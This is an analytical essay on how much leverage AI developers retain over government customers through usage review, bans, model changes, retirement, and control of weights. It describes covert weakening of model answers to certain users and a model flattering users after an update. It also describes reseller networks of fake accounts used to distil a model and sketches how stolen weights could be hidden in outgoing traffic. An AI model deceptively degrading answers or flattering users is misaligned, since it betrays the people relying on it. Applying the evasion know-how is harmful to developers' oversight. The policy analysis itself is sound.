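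OpenAI appears to have found both campaigns itself, helped greatly by the content of the requests. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report they described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine. OpenAI checked such claims against public information and found that the operatives had also taken credit for events they had not caused. Metadata would have shown that a group of accounts disguised their locations, but not that their users had posed as an education authority.

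The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign may have run for about 15 months before the ban was announced. The articles do not show when the operators first used ChatGPT. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire but could not identify the firm. It did not attribute the Russian campaign to a specific group either, but it saw signs of a link to a Russian organisation known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. Neither Antoniuk nor NPR reported when the Russians began using ChatGPT, or where either group went after the ban.

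Earlier bans suggest that a ban mostly delays such operators if they can open a new account or switch to another model. OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had banned accounts linked to the same operation, which was also trying to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of banned users who, like Stop News, worked with several models. In August 2026 the company banned another Russian group, which was promoting a self-described expert community in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

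The ban closest to police use involved one person. In February 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against critics at home and abroad. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI took these as signs of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

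OpenAI learned about a state's programme from one person's requests to edit reports. It would have had no reports to read if the person's employer had bought a zero-retention service or run a model on its own machines. Even in this case, the refusal had limited effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model.

### Barring companies by their owners

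A developer that cannot tell what its customers are doing can still exclude them based on who they are. Anthropic's terms already prohibited use in China and some other places, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any organisation controlled by owners in those places, wherever it operates. The rule covers businesses that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

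Anthropic justified its ownership rule by arguing that the law in authoritarian countries can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer. It did not cite a particular abuse as the trigger. Applying a rule about ownership doesn't require access to the customer's requests, so the rule works even where reviewing them would find nothing.

Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms also cuts off harmless users. A design studio in Singapore with a Chinese parent company falls under the same rule as a supplier to the Chinese army. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies it could affect. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on Anthropic's revenue in the hundreds of millions. A company's willingness to lose that much makes its threats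 more believable, but the expense also explains why developers do not impose such bans often.

Anthropic did not say how long the subsidiaries had been using Claude or what they turned to afterwards. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all develop models, so the largest customers had an in-house substitute. Others could try to buy access from a reseller, and within six months Anthropic described how large that trade had become.

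### Copying a model through its answers

Closing an account does not undo what a customer has already learned from the model. In distillation, an engineer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the replies, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts, and training then favours whatever earns high grades. The weaker model gains some of the stronger model's abilities, usually on the tasks the engineer chose, but the process does not recover the stronger model's weights.

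Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 false accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

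The totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might also reach, so Anthropic had to compare accounts to find the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized requests and shared payment methods. Moonshot's accounts used several access routes, which made them harder to connect, but some of the metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Other companies in the industry helped confirm some of the findings.

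Commercial resellers supplied much of the access to Claude. They ran networks of false accounts across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude, and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic has not said how long each campaign ran before it noticed, but it caught MiniMax's while the copying was still going on. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours, so the operation was well organised and spanned two versions of the model.

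Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic's account has some support from OpenAI, which told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. It is easier to establish that the accounts were false and that Anthropic's terms were breached than to establish how much the copying helped.

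The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the companies' models gained from Claude's answers. DeepSeek made small versions of its R1 model in early 2025 by training them on about 800,000 examples, so even 150,000 well-chosen answers from Claude could have improved a particular skill. But all three companies had capable engineers and highly ranked models, so a good part of their progress must have been their own.

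A ministry with a legitimate account could collect training examples without resellers by saving its requests and the model's replies during ordinary work. After a year, it would have examples covering the tasks it cares about. The developer might forbid it to train another model on them, but the training would happen on the ministry's own machines, where the developer could not see it. Long use of a hosted model can therefore make a customer more dependent on it while also giving the customer some of the material for a replacement. The replacement would probably do worse on unfamiliar work and be unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

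### Whether review deters a government

The cases above all involve somebody who was caught. A defender of usage review could argue that its main benefit is deterrence, because a ministry that fears discovery may never start. The chance of being caught need not be high. If a developer had a 2 per cent chance each month of noticing an abusive programme, it would have about a 38 per cent chance of noticing it within two years. The ministry could then lose access to the model and see the programme reported in the newspapers. To avoid that risk, officials might keep the work off the hosted model and use something weaker. That would be a success for review, but nobody could count how often it happened.

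This argument is somewhat persuasive, but there is little direct evidence for it. Published bans include only people whom review failed to deter, so they cannot show how many others stayed away. The operators who returned after earlier bans were evidently not much afraid, but they were anonymous and had little to lose. A ministry might be more careful because it can be publicly identified and has a budget to protect.

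Unlike the anonymous operator, a ministry can also negotiate for zero retention, an exemption or a sealed deployment. If the developer agrees, the 2 per cent may fall close to zero, and two years of use would add almost nothing to it. Deterrence also requires the customer to believe that someone is looking. Smith wrote that Microsoft had opposed the mass surveillance of civilians for more than two decades, but an Israeli unit apparently stored the calls on Azure anyway. The unit had some reason to expect that Microsoft would not open its files.

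Developers can refuse such terms, and some offices cannot ask for them. A town's police force will probably buy the standard service, and an officer who uses a personal account at work has no contract to negotiate. Review can still deter these users, but it is weakest against a central security ministry, which has the most to offer a developer and can do the most harm with a model.

An assessor should give deterrence some weight when an office uses the standard terms, but very little when the contract removes the logs. Hospitals also ask for such contracts, so a request for one is not evidence of bad intent. But a developer could ask for something in return, such as the right to have a cleared outsider inspect the ministry's own records when someone makes a specific allegation. Microsoft could have used such a right in August 2025 if it had acted before the data moved.

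## Changing, freezing and retiring a hosted model

A developer that doesn't want to close a ministry's account can change the model behind it instead. Officials would see the same window and product name but get different answers. A customer can limit this by choosing a dated version of the model, but only until the developer retires that version. A customer with a sealed copy can decline every change, but its copy then becomes outdated as the developer's other customers move to newer models.

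### Four ways to change the answers

Names like ChatGPT and Claude refer to services, and the developer decides what runs behind them. The most thorough change a developer can make is to replace the weights, either by training the model further or by training another one, and then direct requests to the result. Training can alter anything from the model's tone to what it refuses. Once training is done, switching customers over takes only hours or days.

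Standing instructions are quicker to change than training, because an employee only has to rewrite some text, but they are less reliable, because a model does not always follow them. Many API customers write their own instructions, so a change to the developer's mostly affects people who use the developer's app.

The developer can also make its filters stricter, blocking requests the model would have answered, or send some requests to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that looked like hacking or dangerous biology to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

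When users asked about building advanced AI models, Anthropic instead weakened the answers without telling them. Its methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal signals. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. The company then revised the system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards.

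Even when the rerouting was open, professional testers could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model had answered them, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 per cent.

Anthropic aimed the hidden safeguard at people building AI, but a developer could use the same method on a police force. The model would deliberately overlook some of the names in a stack of reports, and the officers might conclude that the model was not very good. This could appeal to a company that wants to hinder a government without confronting it, but it would be dangerous, because officers who trust a bad answer may arrest the wrong person. If the method became public, hospitals and banks that used the model would wonder whether they could trust the answers they got. Customers were angry about Anthropic's safeguard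 even though the company had disclosed it in the system card.

### GPT-4o's flattery, removal and return

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. The company said that the update drew partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's measurements before release had looked good, although some testers felt that something was slightly off. Late on Sunday the company rewrote the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

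OpenAI could change the instructions overnight and replace the model in about 24 hours, for a service that hundreds of millions of people used. Users noticed the flattery within a weekend, without formal tests, because it was blatant. A subtler change, such as the model becoming slightly less willing to discuss police work, might have gone unnoticed for months.

Users had less success keeping a model they liked. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users objected, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them ample notice of any future retirement (Nairametrics, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model.

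On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and said OpenAI had not given the notice it promised. OpenAI went ahead anyway, although it said business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their own customised assistants until 3 April.

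The first protest won about six more months, but the second got no extension. One likely reason is that far fewer people were still using the model by then. A large ministry could ask for a longer transition in its contract, as businesses do, so it wouldn't need a public campaign.

### Dated versions and how long they last

API customers can usually choose a dated version of a model, which engineers call pinning. For example, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one set of weights from August 2024. The shorter name, gpt-4o, is an alias that points to a dated version, as a reply in the forum thread *Clarification needed* explains, and the developer can later point it to a different one. In one thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains of a "regression" in languages other than English, comparing the undated gpt-realtime-mini with the October 2025 version.

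Pinning a hosted model fixes its weights, but the developer can still change other parts of the service, such as its safeguards. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards after release without changing the model's name, so a customer who had chosen that exact model still got the new behaviour.

Users can keep a fixed version of a hosted model only until the developer retires it. On its own API, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get only about two weeks, and OpenAI reserves the right to move faster if safety or compliance requires it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It also lists the earliest date it might retire each current model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. Google Cloud lists earliest retirement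 dates for many of its stable models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and committed to keeping it until at least 16 October 2026.

The notice customers got in 2026 varied widely. The Google dates below come from Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks changes to developers' documentation.

| Model | Announcement | Last day or shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
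| GPT-5 on OpenAI's API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Dated versions of GPT-4o on OpenAI's API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Google's Imagen 4 image models | 15 June 2026 | 17 August 2026 | 63 days |
| Google's Veo 3.1 video previews | About 30 September 2026 | 22 October 2026 | About 3 weeks |

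For the dated versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave half the notice it promises for generally available models in its published policy, and a customer complained on its forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Such a policy is therefore weaker protection than a clause in the customer's own contract. These versions will still have lasted a long time. The August 2024 version will be about 29 months old when it shuts down, while Claude Opus 4.1, dated 5 August 2025, lasted exactly a year.

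After the retirement date, requests to the model fail. Sixty days is not long for a ministry that has to test a replacement, get security approval and rewrite its instructions. If OpenAI trained a custom version on the ministry's files, that version shuts down with the base model. Replacing it may also be harder, because even existing customers cannot start new training jobs through OpenAI's self-service system from 6 January 2027.

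Retiring a model to put pressure on one government also takes it away from every other customer. The developer can be more selective about exceptions. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date, and it could decline to sell this to a particular ministry. A cloud company may also be involved, since Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude have their own retirement dates.

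A developer can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records any preferences they express. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first retirement to go through this full process. Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying users of its app can still use it, and API customers can apply for access. The company has not promised to keep other retired models available, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

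Although these commitments give customers no right to a retired model, they mean Anthropic could bring one back. A government that lost access when a model was retired could therefore negotiate for its return.

### Testing whether a model has changed

A customer who suspects an unannounced change to a model can test for one. This used to be easier because many APIs let customers lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, until the model gave nearly the same reply each time. A changed reply then strongly suggested a changed model. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so its customers now have to compare batches of answers and allow for chance.

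An interior ministry worried about new refusals could proceed as follows.

1. It writes 500 requests of the kind that the model sometimes refuses, such as asking for a profile of an invented person from invented police reports.
2. It sends each request once and counts the refusals. Suppose there are 50.
3. A month later it sends the same 500 requests with the same instructions and counts again. Suppose there are now 80.
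4. Its software puts all 1,000 answers in one pool, shuffles them, deals them into two piles of 500 and notes the difference in refusals. It does this 10,000 times. If the model has not changed, it makes no difference which month an answer came from, so the shuffled piles show how large a gap chance alone can produce.
5. The ministry concludes that something has changed if fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles give a gap as large as the real one. A gap of 30 would turn up in about 0.6 per cent of them, so here it would raise the alarm.

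Statisticians call this a permutation test. If nothing has changed, it gives a false alarm at most one time in a hundred, so a ministry that ran it every week should expect one about every two years. If the true refusal rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, the test detects the change about 96 times in a hundred. If the rate has risen only from 10 to 12 per cent, it does so about 5 times in a hundred, and the ministry would need roughly 8,700 requests in each round to be 95 per cent sure of noticing.

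The test cannot show whether the developer changed the weights, the instructions or a filter. It is also unlikely to detect a change that affects only rare requests. If a restriction like Fable 5's hidden one affected 0.03 per cent of a ministry's requests, a random sample of 500 would have about a 14 per cent chance of including an affected one. To find it, the ministry would have to guess the restricted subject and write test requests about it.

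### The "trapped in amber" argument

None of this can happen to a sealed copy, which the developer cannot reach. Anthropic made that point to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, when it challenged the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude as a supply chain risk. The court ruled against Anthropic 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and its response to that point is the best argument that a developer keeps some power over such a copy.

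Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. The department could not avoid this influence by keeping an old version, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, Anthropic can exert influence without touching the copy already on the military's network, because the department will eventually need a newer version.

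The majority took "manipulate" in the statute to mean only skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association. It therefore did not have to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Training a model easily fits that definition, but so does the work of every other AI developer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

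The argument is right that the developer decides what goes into the next version. Anthropic could train the next version of Claude to refuse to build profiles of protesters. The Pentagon could not train that refusal away unless it had usable weights and its own engineers, and it might have to choose between accepting the refusal and keeping an old model.

However, the argument leaves out the tests that each new version must pass before the military uses it. These would probably show if a new version had started refusing a broad range of requests, and the department could then keep the old one. In the California case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record did not explain why testing would miss hidden biases.

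One explanation the government could have given is that testers cannot try every request. If a hidden fault affected one request in 100,000, a test with 10,000 random requests would miss it about nine times in ten. A malicious developer could also choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to think of. But this is a reason to worry about any model whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, so changing supplier would not remove the problem. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

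The claim that the department "cannot utilize" an old model is also too strong. A frozen copy doesn't get worse with time. The Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk, but when it decided to remove Claude, it allowed up to 180 days and required Anthropic to keep providing its services in the meantime. It evidently thought the versions it had were worth using for months.

### How fast a frozen copy ages

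A frozen copy falls behind because other models improve. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose the best score on this index rises steadily by 14 points a year. A copy that matched the best model when it was frozen would then trail by 7 points after six months and 28 after two years. If security approval took three months, the copy would already be 3.5 points behind on its first day of use.

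New versions also arrive quickly. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and within six months Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so a copy of Fable 5 frozen at release would already be two versions behind.

Neither an index nor a count of versions measures how much a government would lose by not having the newer model, because the same gap may matter a great deal to one office and hardly at all to another.

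A model's age matters most where the government is competing with someone who has a newer one. An agency that uses AI to find weaknesses in its own networks is worse off once attackers can find weaknesses that its model misses. For this work, the majority's argument is persuasive, and a frozen copy could become a liability within months.

Much of the work of watching a population doesn't require the newest model. A model that could translate phone calls and pick out names in police reports last year can still do it this year. It will not know about recent events, but officials can give it recent documents. Activists might learn to use code words that a newer model would understand better, but a ministry could probably still track dissidents with a frozen copy for years. Withholding the next version therefore does little to prevent this use, which is the one that most needs restraining.

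### Hours, months and what the customer notices

The changes a developer can make differ in how soon they affect a customer and in how easily the customer can detect them.

| Change | How soon it affects the customer | Does pinning a version prevent it? | Can the customer detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same name | Hours or days, once training is done | Yes, until retirement | Large changes easily, small ones only with thousands of test requests |
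| New standing instructions | Minutes or hours | Partly, if the customer writes its own | As for new weights |
| Stricter filters | Hours | No | Yes, if blocked requests return an error |
| Open rerouting to another model | Hours | No | Yes, if the notice reaches the person using the model |
| Hidden weakening of rare requests | Hours | No | Hardly, unless it tests the right subject |
| Retirement | Usually two to six months | No | Yes, from the announcement |
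| No new versions for a frozen copy | Months for cyber defence, perhaps years for clerical work | The copy is already fixed | Yes |

The changes that take effect within hours are possible only if the developer, or a cloud company that cooperates with it, runs the model. Only the last row applies to a sealed copy.

A change that the customer cannot detect gives the developer no leverage, although it may still prevent some harm. Officials who do not know that the model's answers are worse have no reason to stop what they are doing, and may buy a different model. A developer that wants a ministry to change its conduct has to tell it what will happen and why. This warning gives the ministry time to prepare, so the threat works best when the ministry cannot find a replacement before the developer acts.

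## What is lost when weights are published or stolen

A ministry with its own copy of the weights doesn't need a replacement model, because nobody can take the copy away. The developer may have published the weights, someone may have leaked them, or a state may have stolen them and told no one. The model works equally well in each case, but the developer keeps very different amounts of power over its other customers.

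### The four levers once a copy is outside

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the main boundary at the point where anyone can download the weights. Past that point, the four levers fail in different ways, though part of one still works.

The developer loses all ability to review usage. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. They suggest indirect substitutes, such as watching for abuse of similar hosted models and examining modified versions that people post online. Neither would reveal that a ministry was running a copy on its own network.

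After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still close accounts on its own service, but doing so matters less. A ministry that loses its account can download the same model and keep most of its software and instructions. If it lacks the chips to run the model, it can rent access from a company that hosts open weights, without downloading anything. To prevent this, the developer would have to persuade every such company to refuse the ministry.

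The developer can publish a corrected version of the model, but it cannot make anyone install it. OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. Casper and colleagues contrast that case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If evaluators had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could only have warned people and offered something better. A ministry would probably install an update that improved translation and skip one that added refusals. Anyone with the weights and some skill can also remove the refusals that training built in.

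Retiring a model doesn't stop a ministry from using a copy it has already downloaded. The developer's only remaining control over the ministry's access to its models is to withhold the next version. Withholding it matters far more for cyber defence than for sorting police reports.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A copy of a weights file, or a copy of that copy, is identical to the original. Users can check this by computing a short fingerprint of the file and comparing it with the one the developer published. The model can run without any contact with the developer, so an official could carry it on a portable drive into a building with no internet connection and use it there for years.

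Copies of released weights can also spread before the developer takes them down, even if it acts within hours. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a text model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it from Microsoft's page a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

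Meta had lost control of a model the year before without publishing it. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of text models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, and gave copies to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The files spread through BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Within days programmers had the smallest version running on a laptop. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that helped people get the files, but it never got them back. That July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

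Casper and colleagues accept that taking a model down can still make it much less accessible, since many casual users will not look for a mirror or set up their own server. A government has staff who can do both. An assessor should therefore assume that any state can obtain a model that was public even for a few hours, although a model that few people noticed might disappear.

### Release, leak and secret theft

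People often treat these events as one, because each puts the weights beyond the developer's control. They have quite different effects on leverage.

| Event | Who gains | Who knows | What the developer can still do to other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Anyone with enough hardware | Everyone | Close hosted accounts, though customers can switch to a downloaded copy |
| Leak to the public | Anyone willing to use an unlicensed copy | Everyone, usually within days | Keep its hold on customers who fear a lawsuit, but not on a government that ignores one |
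| Secret theft by a state | The thief and anyone it shares with | The thief, and perhaps the developer | Everything it could do before |

A leak mostly ends a developer's control over the customers it would most want to restrain. A bank will probably keep paying for the hosted model because its lawyers would object to an unlicensed copy, but a security ministry may not care whether its copy is licensed.

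Confirmed leaks have often come from outsiders the developer had given a copy to. LLaMA leaked after Meta sent it to researchers. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was one of the company's older models, leaked by a customer's employee. A developer with a sealed deployment in a contractor's data centre therefore relies on the contractor's physical security and employees as well as its own.

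No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading closed model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of using American models' answers to copy them, but that method does not yield the weights. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, since a successful thief would keep quiet and the developer might never notice.

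If a government customer secretly stole a model's weights, the developer would believe it still had leverage over that customer. It might threaten to close the account, not knowing that the government could now run the model itself. To hide the theft, the government might act as if the threat worried it and keep paying for the hosted service.

The need for secrecy would also limit how a state could use a stolen model. Giving it to every police station would give thousands of people a chance to leak it or talk about it, so a state that wanted to hide the theft would probably keep the model within an intelligence agency or a military laboratory, at least at first. It could later use the model more widely by presenting a retrained version as its own work, but outside researchers might recognise the original.

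### Keeping weights from a state

The likelihood of such a theft depends on what protects the weights. The standard scale for that protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

1. Amateurs.
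2. Professionals who try their luck against many targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the leading state cyber agencies.
5. Operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Leading developers seem to be around the third level, which is roughly where Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most were between the second and third levels, with perhaps a few starting on the fourth. Both estimates come from outsiders, and the speaker acknowledged that the companies do not publish their levels.

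Anthropic's admission is better evidence because it doesn't flatter the company. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, says Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer currently meets the standard of protecting against those attackers.

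Anthropic lists ten controls on access to its weights, including approval by two people, hardware security keys and a limit on how much data can leave its systems. It redacted caveats about six of them.

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's replies are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose a service sends ten million replies a day of 4 kilobytes each, or 40 gigabytes. A thief who hid stolen data in that traffic without increasing it by more than a tenth could take 4 gigabytes a day. Stealing the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would then take about 200 days, and the developer might have a newer model by then. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, the same theft would take about 11 minutes. An employee with a portable drive could avoid the network, which is one reason to require a second person's approval.

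Other protections require more staff and delay product work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April 2026, after the company judged its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

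Even that falls well short of the fifth level, which requires buildings and hardware that a company has to plan years ahead. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, confirms that the industry's best current practice does not reach that level.

The companies' stated goals are slightly lower. Anthropic's policy recommends the fourth level for the industry, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Google DeepMind's framework recommended the second to fourth levels, depending on what a model can do, but AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible. Money and competition are part of the reason. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now argues some of its former commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since a company that slowed down alone might fall behind.

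Better review of hosted models could also make theft more tempting. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects protection to become harder partly because stricter checks on customers and defences against copying make every other route to a model without safeguards more difficult.

Probably only a handful of states have agencies that could steal a leading model today. If one of those states is the customer and wants the model badly enough, an assessor should not rely much on the developer remaining the only holder of the weights. Most governments lack such agencies and would need a leak, a corrupt insider or an ally willing to share the model.

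### What survives publication

A developer that publishes its weights usually attaches a licence. *Beyond the Binary* cites Meta's models as evidence that a licence can achieve little, because the Chinese military allegedly used them although the terms explicitly prohibited it. In a June 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some of them from an academy of the Chinese army, described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on one of Meta's early Llama models, with 13 billion weights. The paper does not show that soldiers ever relied on the tool. When journalists reported on the paper that November, Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to stop the tool from working.

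In the same month, Meta gave US defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama. An American contractor has good reason to seek permission because it has a reputation to protect and assets a court can seize. Meta would have had little chance of winning anything from the Chinese army in a Chinese court. A licence can therefore restrain private companies that help a government, particularly foreign companies, even if it does not restrain the government itself.

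Licence terms also get lost as people modify models. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 versions derived from Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Tse and colleagues report that the original restrictions do not reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified version, so a police contractor, for example, could download one without seeing Meta's terms.

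Download platforms such as Hugging Face can remove a model or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms, along with companies that deploy the models, as the main places where users can still be checked. Such checks may help against harassment or fraud by people who rely on one well-known site. But a ministry needs only one download, which a contractor or a student could make for it.

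A staged release lets the developer keep its powers for longer. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in 2026, Z.AI cited the risk of harmful uses and let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, offered an API, and finally published the full weights. If a developer finds police forces using the hosted model to profile dissidents, it can decide not to publish the weights. It can't act on anything it discovers after publication, so the length of the hosted stage matters, and commercial pressure will tend to shorten it.

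Researchers have also developed ways to help identify a model's descendants. Some hide a pattern in the weights, while others compare a modified model with known ones to work out its parent. Mistral's chief executive said that the leaked copy behind Miqu carried a watermark. According to Tse and colleagues, people can defeat both methods with some effort. The methods also work only if someone can examine the copy. They could help a developer show that a state had relabelled a stolen model and sold it abroad, but they wouldn't help detect a copy that stays on a secret network.

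Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training is more durable because the model never learns it and so has nothing to reactivate. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of text that had been removed, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

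Casper and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues found a filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. If a user supplies the missing information in a document, the model may also be able to use it.

Filtering training data does almost nothing to stop a repressive police force from using a model. Finding the names that recur in forty police reports takes only ordinary reading comprehension, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for hospitals and newspapers. Hacking raises a similar difficulty because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate defensive uses from offensive ones.

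The developer can still keep its next model closed. AI Frontiers observed in August 2025 that American companies were settling on releasing open models behind the frontier and keeping their frontier models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta had suggested that it might not publish its most advanced future models. Withholding weights works poorly as a threat against one government, because a developer cannot publish them for everyone except a particular ministry. To deny that ministry the next model, the developer would have to withhold the weights from all other users too, or host the model and refuse the ministry an account.

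### The case for weights that nobody can switch off

Many users of open weights regard the developer's loss of control as the main benefit. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, says that customers want to know they will not become locked into a single provider. Open weights let them keep their data and run a model wherever they need it. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, which can also be breached.

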